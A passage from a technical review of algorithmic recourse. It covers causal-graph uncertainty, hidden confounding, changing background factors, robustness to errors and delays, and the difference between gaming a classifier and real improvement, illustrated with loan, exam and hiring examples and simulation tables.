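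The number of graphs in a Markov equivalence class varies widely. The class contains 20 graphs for a chain of 20 features with no v-structures, but more than 3.6 million for ten features with an arrow between every pair.

Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, faced this problem in biology. They had records of gene activity and vitamin B₂ production in a bacterium, and wanted to predict which genes would change production if knocked out. They calculated each gene's effect under every graph in the class. For normally distributed data, the effect of X on Y is the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and X's parents, or zero if Y is a parent of X. For the effect of A on B, this gives 0.6 and 0. The smallest absolute value is a lower limit on the size of the true effect.

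They also developed a faster version that finds the distinct effects without listing every graph. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) points out that this version doesn't record how many graphs imply each effect, and gives an example in which one effect holds in six graphs out of ten. An adviser willing to accept an action that works under most graphs would need those counts.

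### Searching for one action that works under every graph

Li and colleagues brought this kind of uncertainty into recourse in November 2026. In their opening example, a mortgage applicant can change their savings and their debt, and the data don't show which affects the other. The lowest-cost action under each graph leads to a refusal if the other graph is correct. Setting both gets the applicant approved either way, at a slightly higher total cost of 7.

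Their method fits a separate set of Gaussian-process equations to each graph in the class. For any action, it then calculates a margin under each graph G:

> margin(G) = E[h] − 0.5 − 2 × SD[h]

where h is the classifier's score after the action. This is the cautious condition from the 2020 work with γ = 2, so an action passes under a graph if the margin is at least zero. Worst-case recourse is the cheapest action that passes under every graph.

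That may be too much to ask, so Li and colleagues also define a relaxed version, graph-weighted recourse. The adviser gives each graph a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

> total weight of the graphs under which the action passes ≥ 1 − ε

With equal weights and ε = 0.2, the action has to pass under 80% of the graphs.

This condition counts the graphs under which the classifier accepts the person and ignores by how much. Averaging the classifier's score over the graphs instead would let a very high score under one graph make up for refusals under others. In a test with three features and known equations, the averaging rule found an action for 99% of people, but only 4% of those actions worked. The 80% rule found an action for 94% of people, and 84% of those actions worked.

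Both searches go through the permitted sets of features and try three starting points for each. They adjust the values step by step to reduce

> cost + 200 × (shortfall of the combined pass score below 0.9)

To get the combined pass score, they first convert each graph's margin into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an action that only just passes. The worst-case search combines these numbers with a smooth version of the minimum:

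> −(1/β) × log Σ exp(−β × pass score under G)

The graph-weighted search averages the pass score over 32 graphs drawn at random according to their weights. Suppose an action has a pass score of 0.9 under one graph and 0.2 under another. With β = 20, the smooth minimum is about 0.2, so a search that uses it concentrates on the graph where the action fails. The average is 0.55 if the weights are equal, so the failure has much less influence on the graph-weighted search.

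At every step, each search also checks the current action against all the graphs, using new random samples from the fitted equations. Of the actions that passed, it returns the one that requires the least effort, or reports that it found none.

### When no common action exists

Sometimes no action works under every graph in the class. Li and colleagues prove this for the case where the person can act only on A, the classifier uses only B, and the class contains some graphs in which A causes B and others in which B causes A.

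In a graph where B causes A, changing A leaves B and the score unchanged, so the classifier refuses the person again however much they change A. Because this graph belongs to the class, every possible action fails under at least one graph, even if a small change to A would be enough when A causes B.

A larger example shows how this problem grows as graphs are added. Li and colleagues constructed a class of 20 graphs with one actionable feature and 100 refused people, then added the graphs to the search one at a time. With up to 15 graphs, the worst-case search found an action for everyone. As the number rose from 16 to 20, it found one for 95, 66, 38, 9 and finally 0 people. An exact solver confirmed that no action existed for the rest. With all 20 graphs, 100 people got an action under the relaxed rule when the required weight was 60%, 95 when it was 80% and 38 when it was 90%. Li and colleagues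 chose the classifier and the order of the graphs to produce this decline, so the example shows that such a decline can happen but not how often it does.

### What relaxing the requirement did

For their main tests, Li and colleagues simulated ten datasets per setting, each with 100 refused people. They fitted the equations to only 128 observations and checked every recommended action against the true equations. For comparison, they ran the same search on a single graph picked at random for each person. Each entry gives the number of people out of 1,000 who got an action, then the number whose action worked.

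| Features | One random graph | Worst-case | Graph-weighted, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 945, 557 | 906, 896 | 925, 882 |
| 10 | 683, 367 | 548, 507 | 688, 349 |
| 20 | 433, 181 | 341, 251 | 436, 184 |

With three features, accounting for uncertainty about the causal graph is clearly worthwhile. Worst-case advice worked for 896 people, compared with 557 for advice based on one random graph. Among people who got an action from both methods, the worst-case actions took only about 12% more effort.

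With 20 features, relaxing the requirement raised the number of people given an action from 341 to 436, but successes fell from 251 to 184. All 436 actions had passed a final check on new samples from the fitted models. The relaxed rule did hardly any better than picking a graph at random.

The design of the test explains this. The features formed a chain in which each affected the next, and people could act only on the two ends. In every graph in the class, the arrows lead away from a single starting feature. In 18 of the 20 graphs, that feature is in the middle, so an action at either end affects nothing else. These 18 graphs give the same prediction and together have 90% of the weight, so an action meets the 80% requirement exactly when it would work with no downstream changes. This is the old assumption of independently manipulable features. The relaxed rule could ignore the true graph,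 in which the first feature affects all the others.

It also explains the perfect score on the final check. If an action has no downstream changes, nothing random is sampled, so repeating the check gives the same answer. The worst-case actions, which also had to pass under the other two graphs, did less well on new samples, with 229 of 341 passing. A search that keeps the action requiring the least effort to pass many noisy checks will often keep one that passed by luck.

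The number of graphs that predict an action will work is a poor guide to how likely it is to work, because many graphs can make the same prediction. Unequal weights can help, but only if they favour the right graph. In a separate test on 500 people, with actions in the middle of the chain, Li and colleagues again required graphs holding 80% of the weight to predict that an action would work. Equal weights produced 205 actions, of which 162 worked. Putting 80% of the weight on the true graph produced 236, and all of them worked. Putting it on a wrong graph that exaggerated the benefits of acting produced 258, of which only 38 worked. They deliberately picked a very misleading graph, but an overconfident expert could also put too much weight on a wrong one.

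### Loans with and without direct saving

Li and colleagues also used the simulated loan data from 2020, which has seven features. One set of candidate graphs was the true equivalence class, which has four graphs because the arrows between education and income and between loan amount and duration can each point either way. A larger set of eight also included graphs in which savings affect income instead of the reverse. Each action raised a single feature, and the relaxed rule required half of the weight. The entries again give the number of actions returned and the number that worked, out of 1,000 people.

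| Can people add to savings directly? | Candidate graphs | Worst-case | Graph-weighted, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | 937, 925 | 937, 909 |
| Yes | 8 | 922, 921 | 933, 922 |
| No | 4 | 200, 186 | 225, 191 |
| No | 8 | 19, 17 | 202, 186 |

When people can add to their savings directly, uncertainty about the graph hardly matters. Savings affect no other feature in any of the four graphs, so a deposit, like the $5,000 one in the original loan example, has the same effect under each. Even advice based on one randomly chosen graph worked for over 900 people.

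Without that option, many people would have to raise their income and rely on saving some of it. That still works for some people under the four-graph set. Under the eight-graph set, extra income adds nothing to savings in half of the graphs, and the worst-case search finds an action for only 19 people.

Here the relaxed rule raises the number of successes from 17 to 186, but the gain depends on the exact requirement. At 60% of the weight, an action must pass under five graphs, including at least one in which savings affect income, and the search returns only 31 actions. At 50%, an action can fail under all four graphs in which savings affect income. The result is almost the same as worst-case recourse on the true equivalence class, which returned 200 actions with 186 successes. But those four graphs were outside the equivalence class, so enough data could have ruled them out without relaxing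 the rule.

Relaxation therefore helped in the loan test because the search could ignore wrong graphs, but did harm in the chain test because the ignored graph was the right one. An adviser with a real applicant wouldn't know whether the ignored graphs were wrong. Li and colleagues recommend telling people how much of the graph weight an action covers and under which graphs it fails. That seems sensible, especially if someone then asks whether those graphs are believable.

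All these successes come from simulations, because checking them requires the true equations. Li and colleagues also assume that the adviser has the right set of graphs and that there is no hidden confounding. Their method fits and checks every graph. This took about four seconds per person with 20 features in a chain, but it would be impractical for a class with millions of graphs.

### Narrowing down the graphs

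An adviser would have to learn the set of graphs from data, and the learned set could exclude the true graph. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, address this problem for audits of whether a classifier's decision about someone would change if they belonged to another group. They draw many random resamples of the data and run a graph-learning algorithm on each. They then repeat the audit under every graph in the class that each run returns. If the results vary widely, the audit is unreliable.

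A little background knowledge greatly reduced the uncertainty about the graph. In a simulation with a group attribute and two other features, 100 resamples produced 327 graphs, counting repeats. When Valério and colleagues ruled out any arrow from the other features to the group attribute, the number fell to 109. For a logistic regression classifier, the variance in a person's score across graphs fell by about 95%. A lender can often supply this sort of knowledge, for instance that today's salary can't have affected a degree earned ten years ago.

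Li and colleagues suggest weighting each graph by how often it appears across resamples. This would account for uncertainty about which features have an arrow between them, but not about the arrow's direction within a class. For A and B, every resample that detects the correlation adds one graph in each direction, so the weights stay equal however much data the lender collects. Graph-learning algorithms also make assumptions that real data often violate, including that there are no hidden common causes and no selection bias. A lender's records probably do have selection bias, because they cover only people who chose to apply.

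The form of the equations can sometimes reveal the causal direction. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) explains that when noise is additive, usually only the correct direction leaves a background factor independent of the cause. The main exception is a straight-line relationship with normal distributions, as in the example of A and B. If the relationship rises and then falls, the direction is always identifiable under the paper's conditions. The method of Li and colleagues assumes additive noise under every graph in the class. But if the true relationships are curved and the assumption holds for the true graph, it will usually fail for the others, and a test of fit could discard many of them before the search begins.

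An adviser could also ask applicants how they would respond to a change. In *Personalized Causal Recourse*, Tampieri, De Toni and Giudici (2026) propose a system that asks each person a series of questions before recommending anything, and updates its estimate of that person's causal model after each answer. This could pick up differences that a lender's records miss, such as whether someone would save a raise or spend it. So far they have tested it only on simulated answers, and it had trouble with complex non-linear relationships. Real applicants may also be wrong about what they would do with more money.

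### Hidden confounding

A and B could also be correlated because something unrecorded affects both. Raising A by 1 would then add only 1 to the score, as it does when B causes A. But if there is both a hidden cause and an arrow from A to B, any effect of A on B would fit the data. Each unit of A could lower B by 1.2, for example, while a hidden cause pushes both features up enough to produce the correlation of 0.6. Raising A by 1 would then lower the score by 0.2. Setting both features 0.8 higher would still work, since the score depends on nothing else, but many people can't set every feature that a classifier uses.

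The bounding method described earlier (von Kügelgen et al., 2021) finds the lowest expected score an action could lead to when there may be hidden confounding. If any group of features may share a hidden cause, the calculation is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Ruling out a hidden cause for certain pairs of features usually narrows the range of possible scores but makes the calculation harder, because it then involves products of unknown quantities. How best to solve it is still an open question.

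They report preliminary evidence that the method can find an action whose lowest expected score is above 0.5, but only for some combinations of classifier, data and person. They also suggest showing people the range of expected scores and the cost for each action and letting them choose, which would suit someone who is in a position to take a risk.

Their method requires knowing the directions of the arrows, while Li and colleagues allow uncertainty about the directions but assume there are no hidden causes. An adviser unsure about both the directions and hidden causes could calculate the lowest expected score for an action under each candidate graph and use the smallest. But allowing hidden causes also increases the number of candidate graphs, because two features can then be correlated with no arrow between them.

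*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (2019) takes a more optimistic approach. Its method, REVISE, trains a model to estimate hidden factors from the recorded features, then searches for changes in those factors that would improve the outcome. The main assumption is that the model can estimate hidden confounders reasonably well, which is hard to check because models with very different hidden causes can fit the same records. The search may also change hidden factors that the person can't. For example, if family wealth has raised both an applicant's salary and their savings, the search could improve the outcome by increasing family wealth.

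## What changes between the refusal and the next application

A student who fails an exam and retakes it two weeks later may have slept better or be under more stress the second time. The structural counterfactuals used so far leave out such changes because they keep a person's background factors fixed. Plečko and colleagues object that when people act on advice and then return, their background factors have partly changed. This objection applies even when the adviser has the right causal graph and equations.

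### A student who retakes an exam

In their example, students can go to office hours before an exam, and

> score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

Office hours is 1 for a student who attends and 0 for one who doesn't. Ability, stress and sleep are independent background factors, each with a standard normal distribution. The pass mark is 1.

Suppose a student skips office hours and scores −1, with background factors contributing −1 in total. If they attend next time and nothing else changes, they will score 0 and fail again. If they attend and all three background factors take new values, the factors' total contribution is equally likely to be above or below zero. The student passes if it is zero or higher, so they have a 50% chance.

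The realistic case is probably in between, with the same ability but new stress and sleep. Ability accounts for 4 of the 6 units of variance in the contribution, so on average two-thirds of the −1 will carry over to the retake. The new contribution has a mean of −0.67 and a variance of 10/3, which gives a 36% chance of passing.

| Background factors at the retake | Scored −1, skips office hours again | Scored −1, attends | Scored 0.5, attends |
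|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Same ability, new stress and sleep | 18% | 36% | 57% |
| All new | 34% | 50% | 50% |

Keeping the background factors fixed makes the prediction too confident in both directions. The student who scored −1 appears certain to fail and the one who scored 0.5 appears certain to pass, although their real chances of passing are 36% and 57%. The first student also has an 18% chance of passing without following the advice, so a pass at the retake wouldn't prove that the office hours had helped.

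A score doesn't reveal which background factors produced it. Another student scores 0 without attending, with an ability of 1, a stress of 1 and a sleep of −1. Judging by the score alone, this student has a 50% chance of passing after attending. Someone who knew the student's ability would put the chance at 92%. (The paper's figure is 76%, because the calculation leaves out the factor of 2 on ability.)

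Others had made similar points. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* mentions a student's mental state on the day of a test as a random influence on the outcome. In *Counterfactuals for the Future*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2022) proposed "forward-looking" counterfactuals for cases where a person's background factors are partly stable over time. They found that choosing a treatment using these counterfactuals can give counterintuitively different results from choosing it by its interventional effect.

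### Fixed and resampled background factors

Plečko and colleagues split a person's background factors u into a fixed part, such as genetics or ability, and a variable part, such as recent sleep. A distribution P(u\* | u) then gives the probability of each set of background factors u\* at the second application for someone who had u at the first. The adviser looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

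> P(approved at the second application | features at the first) ≥ a chosen threshold

This looks like the earlier condition, but the probability now also covers what will change before the person returns. If u\* always equals u, the two problems are the same.

A lender that has only first applications can't learn P(u\* | u) from them, so it has to make an assumption. The paper proposes post-recourse stability, under which features that the action can't affect keep exactly the same background factors. For features that the action can affect, the fixed part of the background factors stays the same, and the variable part comes from the same distribution as before, given the fixed part.

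The assumption can hold if some students sleep better before a retake and others sleep worse, but not if students sleep worse on average. Suppose retakes raise average stress by 1 and lower average sleep by 1. The student who scored −1 then has only a 7% chance of passing after attending, instead of 36%. Stability also fails if people do better on a standardised test simply because they have taken it before.

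When it does hold, records of first applications are more useful. Plečko and colleagues prove that, among people with the same values of a feature's causes, the feature will then have the same distribution after they act as it has in those records. If every student attended office hours before the retake, for example, scores would average 1 and have a variance of 6, just as they do among students who attended the first time.

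The assumption that features the action can't affect will stay the same seems too strong for a long wait. Savings don't affect salary, so the assumption rules out any change in the loan applicant's salary during a year spent building up savings, but they could easily lose some overtime in that year.

For the applicant who seeks a raise, the result depends on how much of the $2,500 in extra savings remains at the next application. Suppose the savings rate is exactly 30% and the background factors for balance are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2,500 at both applications.

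| Correlation between old and new background factors | Raise for an even chance | Raise for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.9 | $10,500 | about $14,100 |
| 0.5 | $12,500 | about $19,600 |
| 0 | $15,000 | about $23,200 |

The top row is the original structural counterfactual, and the bottom row is the subpopulation method, which ignores the applicant's old balance. Even a correlation of 0.9 adds about 40% to the raise needed for a 95% chance of success. So an adviser who wants to be reasonably sure of success needs a good idea of how stable people's finances are, which can't be learned from a single application.

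### Linking earlier and later ranks

Plečko and colleagues offer a method for advisers who have only first applications. It describes a person by their rank among people with the same causes. The student who scored −1 is at the 34th percentile of those who skipped office hours. To pass after attending, they need to rank at or above the 50th percentile of those who attend.

A copula is a distribution that links two ranks. The paper uses Frank's copula, under which the share of people with an earlier rank of at most u and a later rank of at most v is

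> C(u, v) = −(1/θ) · log[1 + (e^(−θu) − 1)(e^(−θv) − 1) / (e^(−θ) − 1)]

The number θ sets the strength of the link. Kendall's τ, a more intuitive measure, is the share of pairs of people who stay in the same order minus the share who swap. If τ is 1, everybody keeps their rank, which is the assumption that gave a single answer in the income example. If τ is 0, the old rank doesn't help predict the new one.

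For each feature downstream of the action, the method finds the person's old rank and draws many possible new ranks from the copula. It then converts each new rank into a value using the new values of the feature's causes. The estimated chance of success is the share of draws that the classifier approves. For the student who scored −1, the estimate is 0% at τ = 1, about 29% at τ = 0.5 and 50% at τ = 0.

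The adviser can't learn τ from first applications, so they have to try several values and see how much the answer changes. The choice of copula also affects the answer. In the exam example, when only ability persists, τ is about 0.46. Frank's copula with that τ gives the student a 31% chance, but the true figure is 36%, because normal distributions link the ranks in a slightly different pattern.

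Plečko and colleagues tried the method on FICO's public data about 10,459 applicants for home-equity lines of credit, using ten features and an assumed causal graph. They looked at refused applicants who had a record of late payment on more than 30% of their credit accounts and balances above 50% of their credit limits. The action lowered the share of accounts with late payments to 15% and balances to 20% of the limits. As expected, the predicted scores spread out more as τ fell from 1 to 0.7.

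The test shows how the sensitivity analysis works, but the action isn't very realistic. Someone who had paid late on 6 of 20 accounts would have to open another 20 and pay on time every time to bring the share down from 30% to 15%.

### Learning from people who return

A lender can estimate τ if it has records of the same people before and after they act, which Plečko and colleagues call recourse data. Their method computes each person's rank before and after acting and picks the τ that makes the later ranks most probable given the earlier ones. It then simulates new ranks from the fitted copula and compares them with the real ones. If the two don't look similar, the copula may have the wrong shape, the background factors may be unstable, or the causal graph may be wrong.

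Records like these could also help distinguish between the steady and reversing income models described earlier, by showing whether people keep or reverse their rank when they move to commission.

With enough recourse data, the lender needs neither the copula nor the stability assumption. It can fit a model that predicts each later value from the earlier value, the earlier causes and the later causes. Plečko and colleagues prove that including the earlier information helps when the equations are linear and the distributions normal. Given enough data, it reduces the variance of the prediction error from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between the old and new background factors. In the exam example, ρ is 2/3, so the variance falls from 6 to 10/3.

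The home-equity data don't contain later applications, so to test these two methods, they fitted equations to a simplified version of the data and simulated both the first and later applications. In one simulation, Frank's copula linked the ranks with τ = 2/3. In the other, everyone's later rank was at least as high as their earlier one, which breaks both assumptions. With 5,000 first applications and 500 returning applicants, the check rejected the copula about as rarely as it should in the first simulation and usually detected the problem in the second.

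For the second simulation, they also compared predictions for 50 new people. Predictions from both applications were the most accurate, followed by those from only the later causes, and then those from the copula method. This is a fair demonstration that a wrong stability assumption can do more harm than ignoring the earlier application, but the simulated change was extreme, since nobody's rank fell.

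### Only refused people supply the data

Someone who gets a loan has no reason to change anything and reapply, so recourse data cover only people who were refused. A lender that simply compares these applicants' earlier and later features will be misled, because the applicants had worse luck than average the first time.

In the exam example, students who skipped office hours and failed scored −1.37 on average. If they all attend before the retake and only ability persists, they will average 0.09. Office hours account for exactly 1 point of this gain of about 1.46, and the other 0.46 comes from stress and sleep returning to normal.

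Plečko and colleagues avoid this error by always conditioning on what the adviser saw at the first application. Only some refused applicants will act on the advice, but the researchers' methods can account for this if the decision to act depends only on recorded features. The lender then gives more weight to the types of people who rarely act.

Estimating the effect of a change is harder if the decision to try again depends on background factors, a case the paper leaves for future work. Suppose students can cancel a retake after sleeping badly. Those who show up will have slept unusually well, so their results will make office hours seem more effective than they are. The same bias could arise if loan applicants wait until they feel financially secure before reapplying.

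### Errors in the application

The recorded features may also be wrong from the start, and the easiest action that would reverse the refusal leaves no room for error. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how small an error could make the advice fail. On five datasets, between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation was enough. In one dataset, age has a standard deviation of 13.6 years, so for age alone the error would be between 50 days and seven minutes.

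A lender could promise to approve anyone who follows its advice, whatever happens in the meantime. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give the example of a bank that promises a customer a loan if they save more. By the time the customer has saved the money, their working hours have fallen, and the bank's model still predicts that they will default. Granting the loan could bankrupt them, but their effort would be wasted if the bank refused. The researchers therefore want the advice to include a safety margin from the start.

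Their margin covers any small change to the person's features, along with its downstream effects. This suits real changes better than clerical errors. If the loan applicant's salary falls by $1,000 before the raise, their balance will also fall by $300, and they will need a raise of $11,000 instead of $10,000. If the lender recorded the salary $1,000 too high, the balance is unaffected and a raise of $10,400 is enough.

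When the classifier and the equations are both linear, adding the margin is the same as raising the approval threshold during the search. Every action found this way withstood errors of the planned size. For neural networks, some actions failed when the planned error was a tenth of a standard deviation or more.

The extra effort falls on the applicant. To shift some of the burden, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest training the classifier to rely more on features that people can change and to respond to small changes in a nearly linear way. This increased the share of people with a robust action, sometimes doubling it. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two datasets and didn't fall on the other three. That loss seems reasonable, although a lender would have to be willing to accept it.

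### Following advice imprecisely

Even with perfect records, people rarely do exactly what the advice says. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, give the example of someone who needs a $500 raise and gets $505, or $499.95. If the advice aims exactly at the threshold and errors are equally likely in either direction, it will fail half the time. For a linear score with normally distributed errors,

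> chance of failure = 1 − Φ(margin above the threshold / standard deviation of the final score)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the loan applicant's final balance has a standard deviation of $500 around its target, so that their score has one of $2,500. A raise of $10,000 then fails 50% of the time, one of $10,400 about 35% of the time, and one of $11,600 about 5% of the time.

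The PROBE method lets people choose the failure rate they will accept and searches for a small change that meets it. On census data with a linear classifier, the method of Wachter and colleagues failed 46% of the time, and its recommended changes had an average size of 0.62. PROBE, with a limit of 35%, failed 34% of the time, with an average change of 1.56. The method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues failed only 2% of the time, but its average change was 2.68. With a neural network, the Dominguez-Olmedo method produced working advice for 3% of people, compared with 99% for PROBE.

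Giving people this choice makes sense, since someone who can easily reapply may prefer to take a risk. But the simulated errors had a standard deviation of a tenth of each feature's range, which is much larger than a raise falling five cents short. With smaller errors, the less demanding advice would look better if it included even a modest margin.

PROBE also ignores downstream changes, and these changes can make a shortfall worse. If the loan applicant gets a $9,500 raise instead of $10,000, they also save $150 less, so they miss the threshold by $1,250, not $500.

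Errors can add up when advice has several steps. In a synthetic example, *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) found that a shorter recommendation failed 3% of the time and a longer one 12%. A one-step plan may therefore be better than a slightly easier plan with three steps.

### How long an action takes to work

The $10,000 raise qualifies the loan applicant only because it also adds $3,000 to their savings, and the causal model doesn't specify when that money arrives. Suppose the applicant saves 30% of their extra pay, or $250 a month. If they reapply on the day of the raise, their score is $210,000 and the lender refuses them. After six months it is $217,500, still too low. They qualify after a full year, when the extra savings reach $3,000.

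*The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* argues that ignoring delays also distorts the choice of action. In its example, education improves a person's skills, and skills raise their salary. Someone who wants a higher salary can go to college or take a training course. If education has a large enough effect on skills, a causal method will recommend college, even though the course would raise their salary years earlier. Actions at the start of a long causal chain can look better than they are because they affect so many other features.

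The paper proposes labelling each arrow in the causal graph with the time its effect takes, and adding a term to the cost:

> cost = size of the change + λ × time until the last effect reaches the outcome

Suppose a degree takes 3 units of effort and four years, while a course takes 4 units and six months. The degree is the better option if only effort matters, but the course is better if each year of waiting counts as more than about 0.29 units of effort.

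Waiting for the last effect can be too strict, because one slow but trivial effect would make the whole action look slow. An alternative is to average the times, giving more weight to the chains that contribute most. For someone who has to buy a house within two months, it is simpler to treat the deadline as a constraint and look for the easiest action that meets it.

To show the distortion, the researchers simulated loan applicants with a model based on the German credit data. For the same effort, more education improved the outcome by 0.181 and more income improved it by 0.137, so a method that ignored time would favour education. However, the researchers wrote new equations for this test, and under the simulated loan equations from 2020, the figures were 0.000 for education and 0.058 for income, so the same method would have favoured income. The bias is therefore possible, but how common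 it is depends on the true equations.

### Moving targets

While an applicant works to follow a recommendation, rents, wages and interest rates keep changing. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) studied advice in a simulated world that changes in this way. They kept the classifier fixed, so their study leaves out any retraining in response to the advice.

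In one model, everyone gets new background factors at each time step, and the past matters only through a person's earlier features. It is then provably impossible to calculate exactly what an action will do for an individual in the future, unless the background factors don't vary at all. This rules out identifying with certainty the action that takes the least effort, but an action can still have a good chance of working.

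Advice for groups of similar people stays valid longer. If the population's features fluctuate around a stable pattern, the best action today is also the best action later. This may not hold if the features follow a trend. Suppose rising rents take $50 a month out of the loan applicant's savings. The applicant will need a raise of $11,200 if they reapply after a year, and $12,400 after two years.

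A fixed safety margin only delays the problem. The $11,000 raise that protects the applicant against a $500 error in their balance would be enough for ten months of rising rents, but after that it would be too small. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually make the advice fail.

They suggest forecasting instead. Their method uses a model of how features change over time to sample many possible futures for the person. It finds the future in which the current action does worst, adjusts the action to do better there, and repeats this until the action works in all the sampled futures.

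They tested it on three datasets with added trends, learning the equations from data up to step 50. The table shows the share of actions that worked at step 50 and at step 100.

| Data | Best method without a forecast, step 50 | With a forecast, step 50 | Best method without a forecast, step 100 | With a forecast, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 92% | 82% | 39% | 72% |
| Adult | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
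| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 100% | 100% | 87% | 78% |

Forecasting helped a lot on the loan data, where income followed a trend. The forecasting method recommended changing income, while the others left it out and relied on savings. But its success rate at step 100 had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across ten runs, so most of the advice must have failed in some of them. On the COMPAS data, the forecast underestimated the trend, and a method with no forecast did better. The forecasting method did best there too when it was given a perfect forecast.

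De Toni and colleagues argue that asking for new advice when ready to reapply may not help, because that advice would also take time to follow and could be out of date by the time the person had finished. This is convincing for a degree, which is of little use until it is complete, but less so for savings, since someone who saves every month can raise their target as conditions change.

### Evidence from real applicants

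Li and colleagues list execution, recorded features, changes in the classifier and changes over time as separate lines of robustness research. A real applicant may face all of these problems at once, but the experiments above simulate people who face only one at a time.

Banks have records of people who reapply, but De Toni and colleagues say these are usually proprietary, and that they could not fully evaluate their method without such data. They suggest that lawmakers could help. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers use data from large online platforms, and a similar rule, with privacy safeguards, could cover lenders.

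Plečko and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Caglayan and colleagues of repeated consumer loan applications. To test recourse, though, researchers would need to know what advice each person received, what they did about it, and what their features were at both applications. They would also need to follow similar people who reapplied without acting on the advice, because some of them would be approved anyway, like the 18% of students who pass the retake without going to office hours.

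## When advice improves the score but not the outcome

Under the methods described so far, advice succeeds if the person gets approved. But a lender uses its model to predict who will repay, and some ways of getting approved don't make repayment more likely. Researchers therefore distinguish acceptance, a favourable prediction, from improvement, a favourable change in the real outcome, and they call acceptance without improvement gaming.

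### A degree or more commits

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* uses the example of a company that screens applicants for software engineering jobs. In past data, good engineers tend to have a relevant degree and be active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A degree teaches skills, so it is a cause of skill. Frequent commits (saved changes to code) are an effect of skill, and tools can generate them automatically.

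Suppose that

> skill = education + background factor
>
> commits = skill + background factor

where education and the two background factors are independent and follow standard normal distributions. The company can't observe skill, and regards people as qualified if theirs is at least 0. Its best estimate of someone's skill is the average of their education and commits, so it interviews anyone for whom the two add up to at least 0.

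One applicant scores −1 on both features, and the company refuses them.

| Action | Education | Commits | Decision | Chance of being qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | Refuse | 8% |
| Add 2 to commits | −1 | 1 | Interview | 8% |
| Add 1 to education | 0 | 0 | Interview | 50% |

More education raises skill, which raises commits, so one extra unit of education raises the score as much as two extra units of commits. If a unit of education takes five times as much effort as a unit of commits, the same increase in score takes 5 units of effort through education and 2 through commits.

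Standard causal recourse will therefore recommend increasing commits. It correctly predicts that education will increase commits and that commits will not increase education, but it recommends gaming because its objective includes only the company's decision and not the applicant's skill.

The company could remove the incentive by ignoring commits, but then only 75% of its decisions would be correct, compared with 83% when it uses both features.

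### Aiming at the outcome

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, proposed changing the advice instead. They add the real outcome Y to the causal model and look for the action that solves

> minimise cost(a; x) subject to P(Y = 1 after action a | what the adviser knows) ≥ γ

where γ is the chance of improvement that the person asks for. The classifier's decision doesn't appear in the problem. König and colleagues argue that requiring acceptance as well would either be redundant or rule out real improvements that the classifier fails to recognise.

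Like standard causal recourse, the method has an individual version and a subpopulation version. In the individual version, abduction is harder than usual because the adviser hasn't observed Y, so the method infers the background factors separately for each possible value of Y and weights the results by how likely that value is. The applicant has to add about 2.16 to their education for a 95% chance of being qualified.

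The subpopulation version is again based on people who match the applicant on the features that the action can't affect. Here the action can affect every feature, so this version doesn't use the applicant's old commits as evidence of their skill, and it recommends increasing education by about 2.65. Neither version recommends extra commits, because they don't change skill.

### When improvement brings acceptance

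Someone can become qualified and still be refused if the company's model doesn't detect the change. König and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance of acceptance. It applies when the model's average predicted probability for people who take the action equals their real chance of improvement, γ. If the company accepts people whose predicted probability is above t, then

> chance of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

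This is because the predicted probability is at most t for refused people and at most 1 for accepted people. With a threshold of 0.5, the average can reach 0.95 only if the company accepts at least 90% of the people. If γ is only 0.5, the formula doesn't guarantee that the company accepts anyone.

In the subpopulation version, the company's ordinary model meets the condition if it is as accurate as its features allow, there is no hidden confounding, and people's new features are within the range of the training data. Acting on a cause of skill doesn't change how the features as a whole relate to skill, so the model stays accurate.

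The individual version needs more, because the adviser has seen both applications and the company's model uses only the second. In one example, a course level affects skill, which affects a portfolio rating. Each step adds one level with probability 1/2, and the rating can't exceed 2. Someone with a course level of 0 and a rating of 2 must have gained a level at both steps, so if they raise their course level to 1, their skill will certainly be 2. A model that uses only the new course level and the rating of 2 would give that a probability of two-thirds. (The paper's figure of one half omits the cap on the rating.) König and colleagues suggest that the company judge returning applicants with a second model that also uses their first application and the action they took.

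The results for the subpopulation version also suggest a simple repair for standard causal recourse, which is to recommend changes only to causes of the outcome. An action that brings the average predicted probability to 0.5 then gives the group at least an even chance of improvement.

### Improvement in the simulations

König and colleagues tested the methods in four simulations, using the true causal equations. These are the results for the individual versions, where standard causal recourse targeted 95% acceptance and the new method targeted 95% improvement. Costs can be compared only within a simulation.

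| Simulation | Method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by a refitted model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features are causes | Standard | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| One feature is an effect | Standard | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Hiring | Standard | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
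| Covid screening | Standard | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

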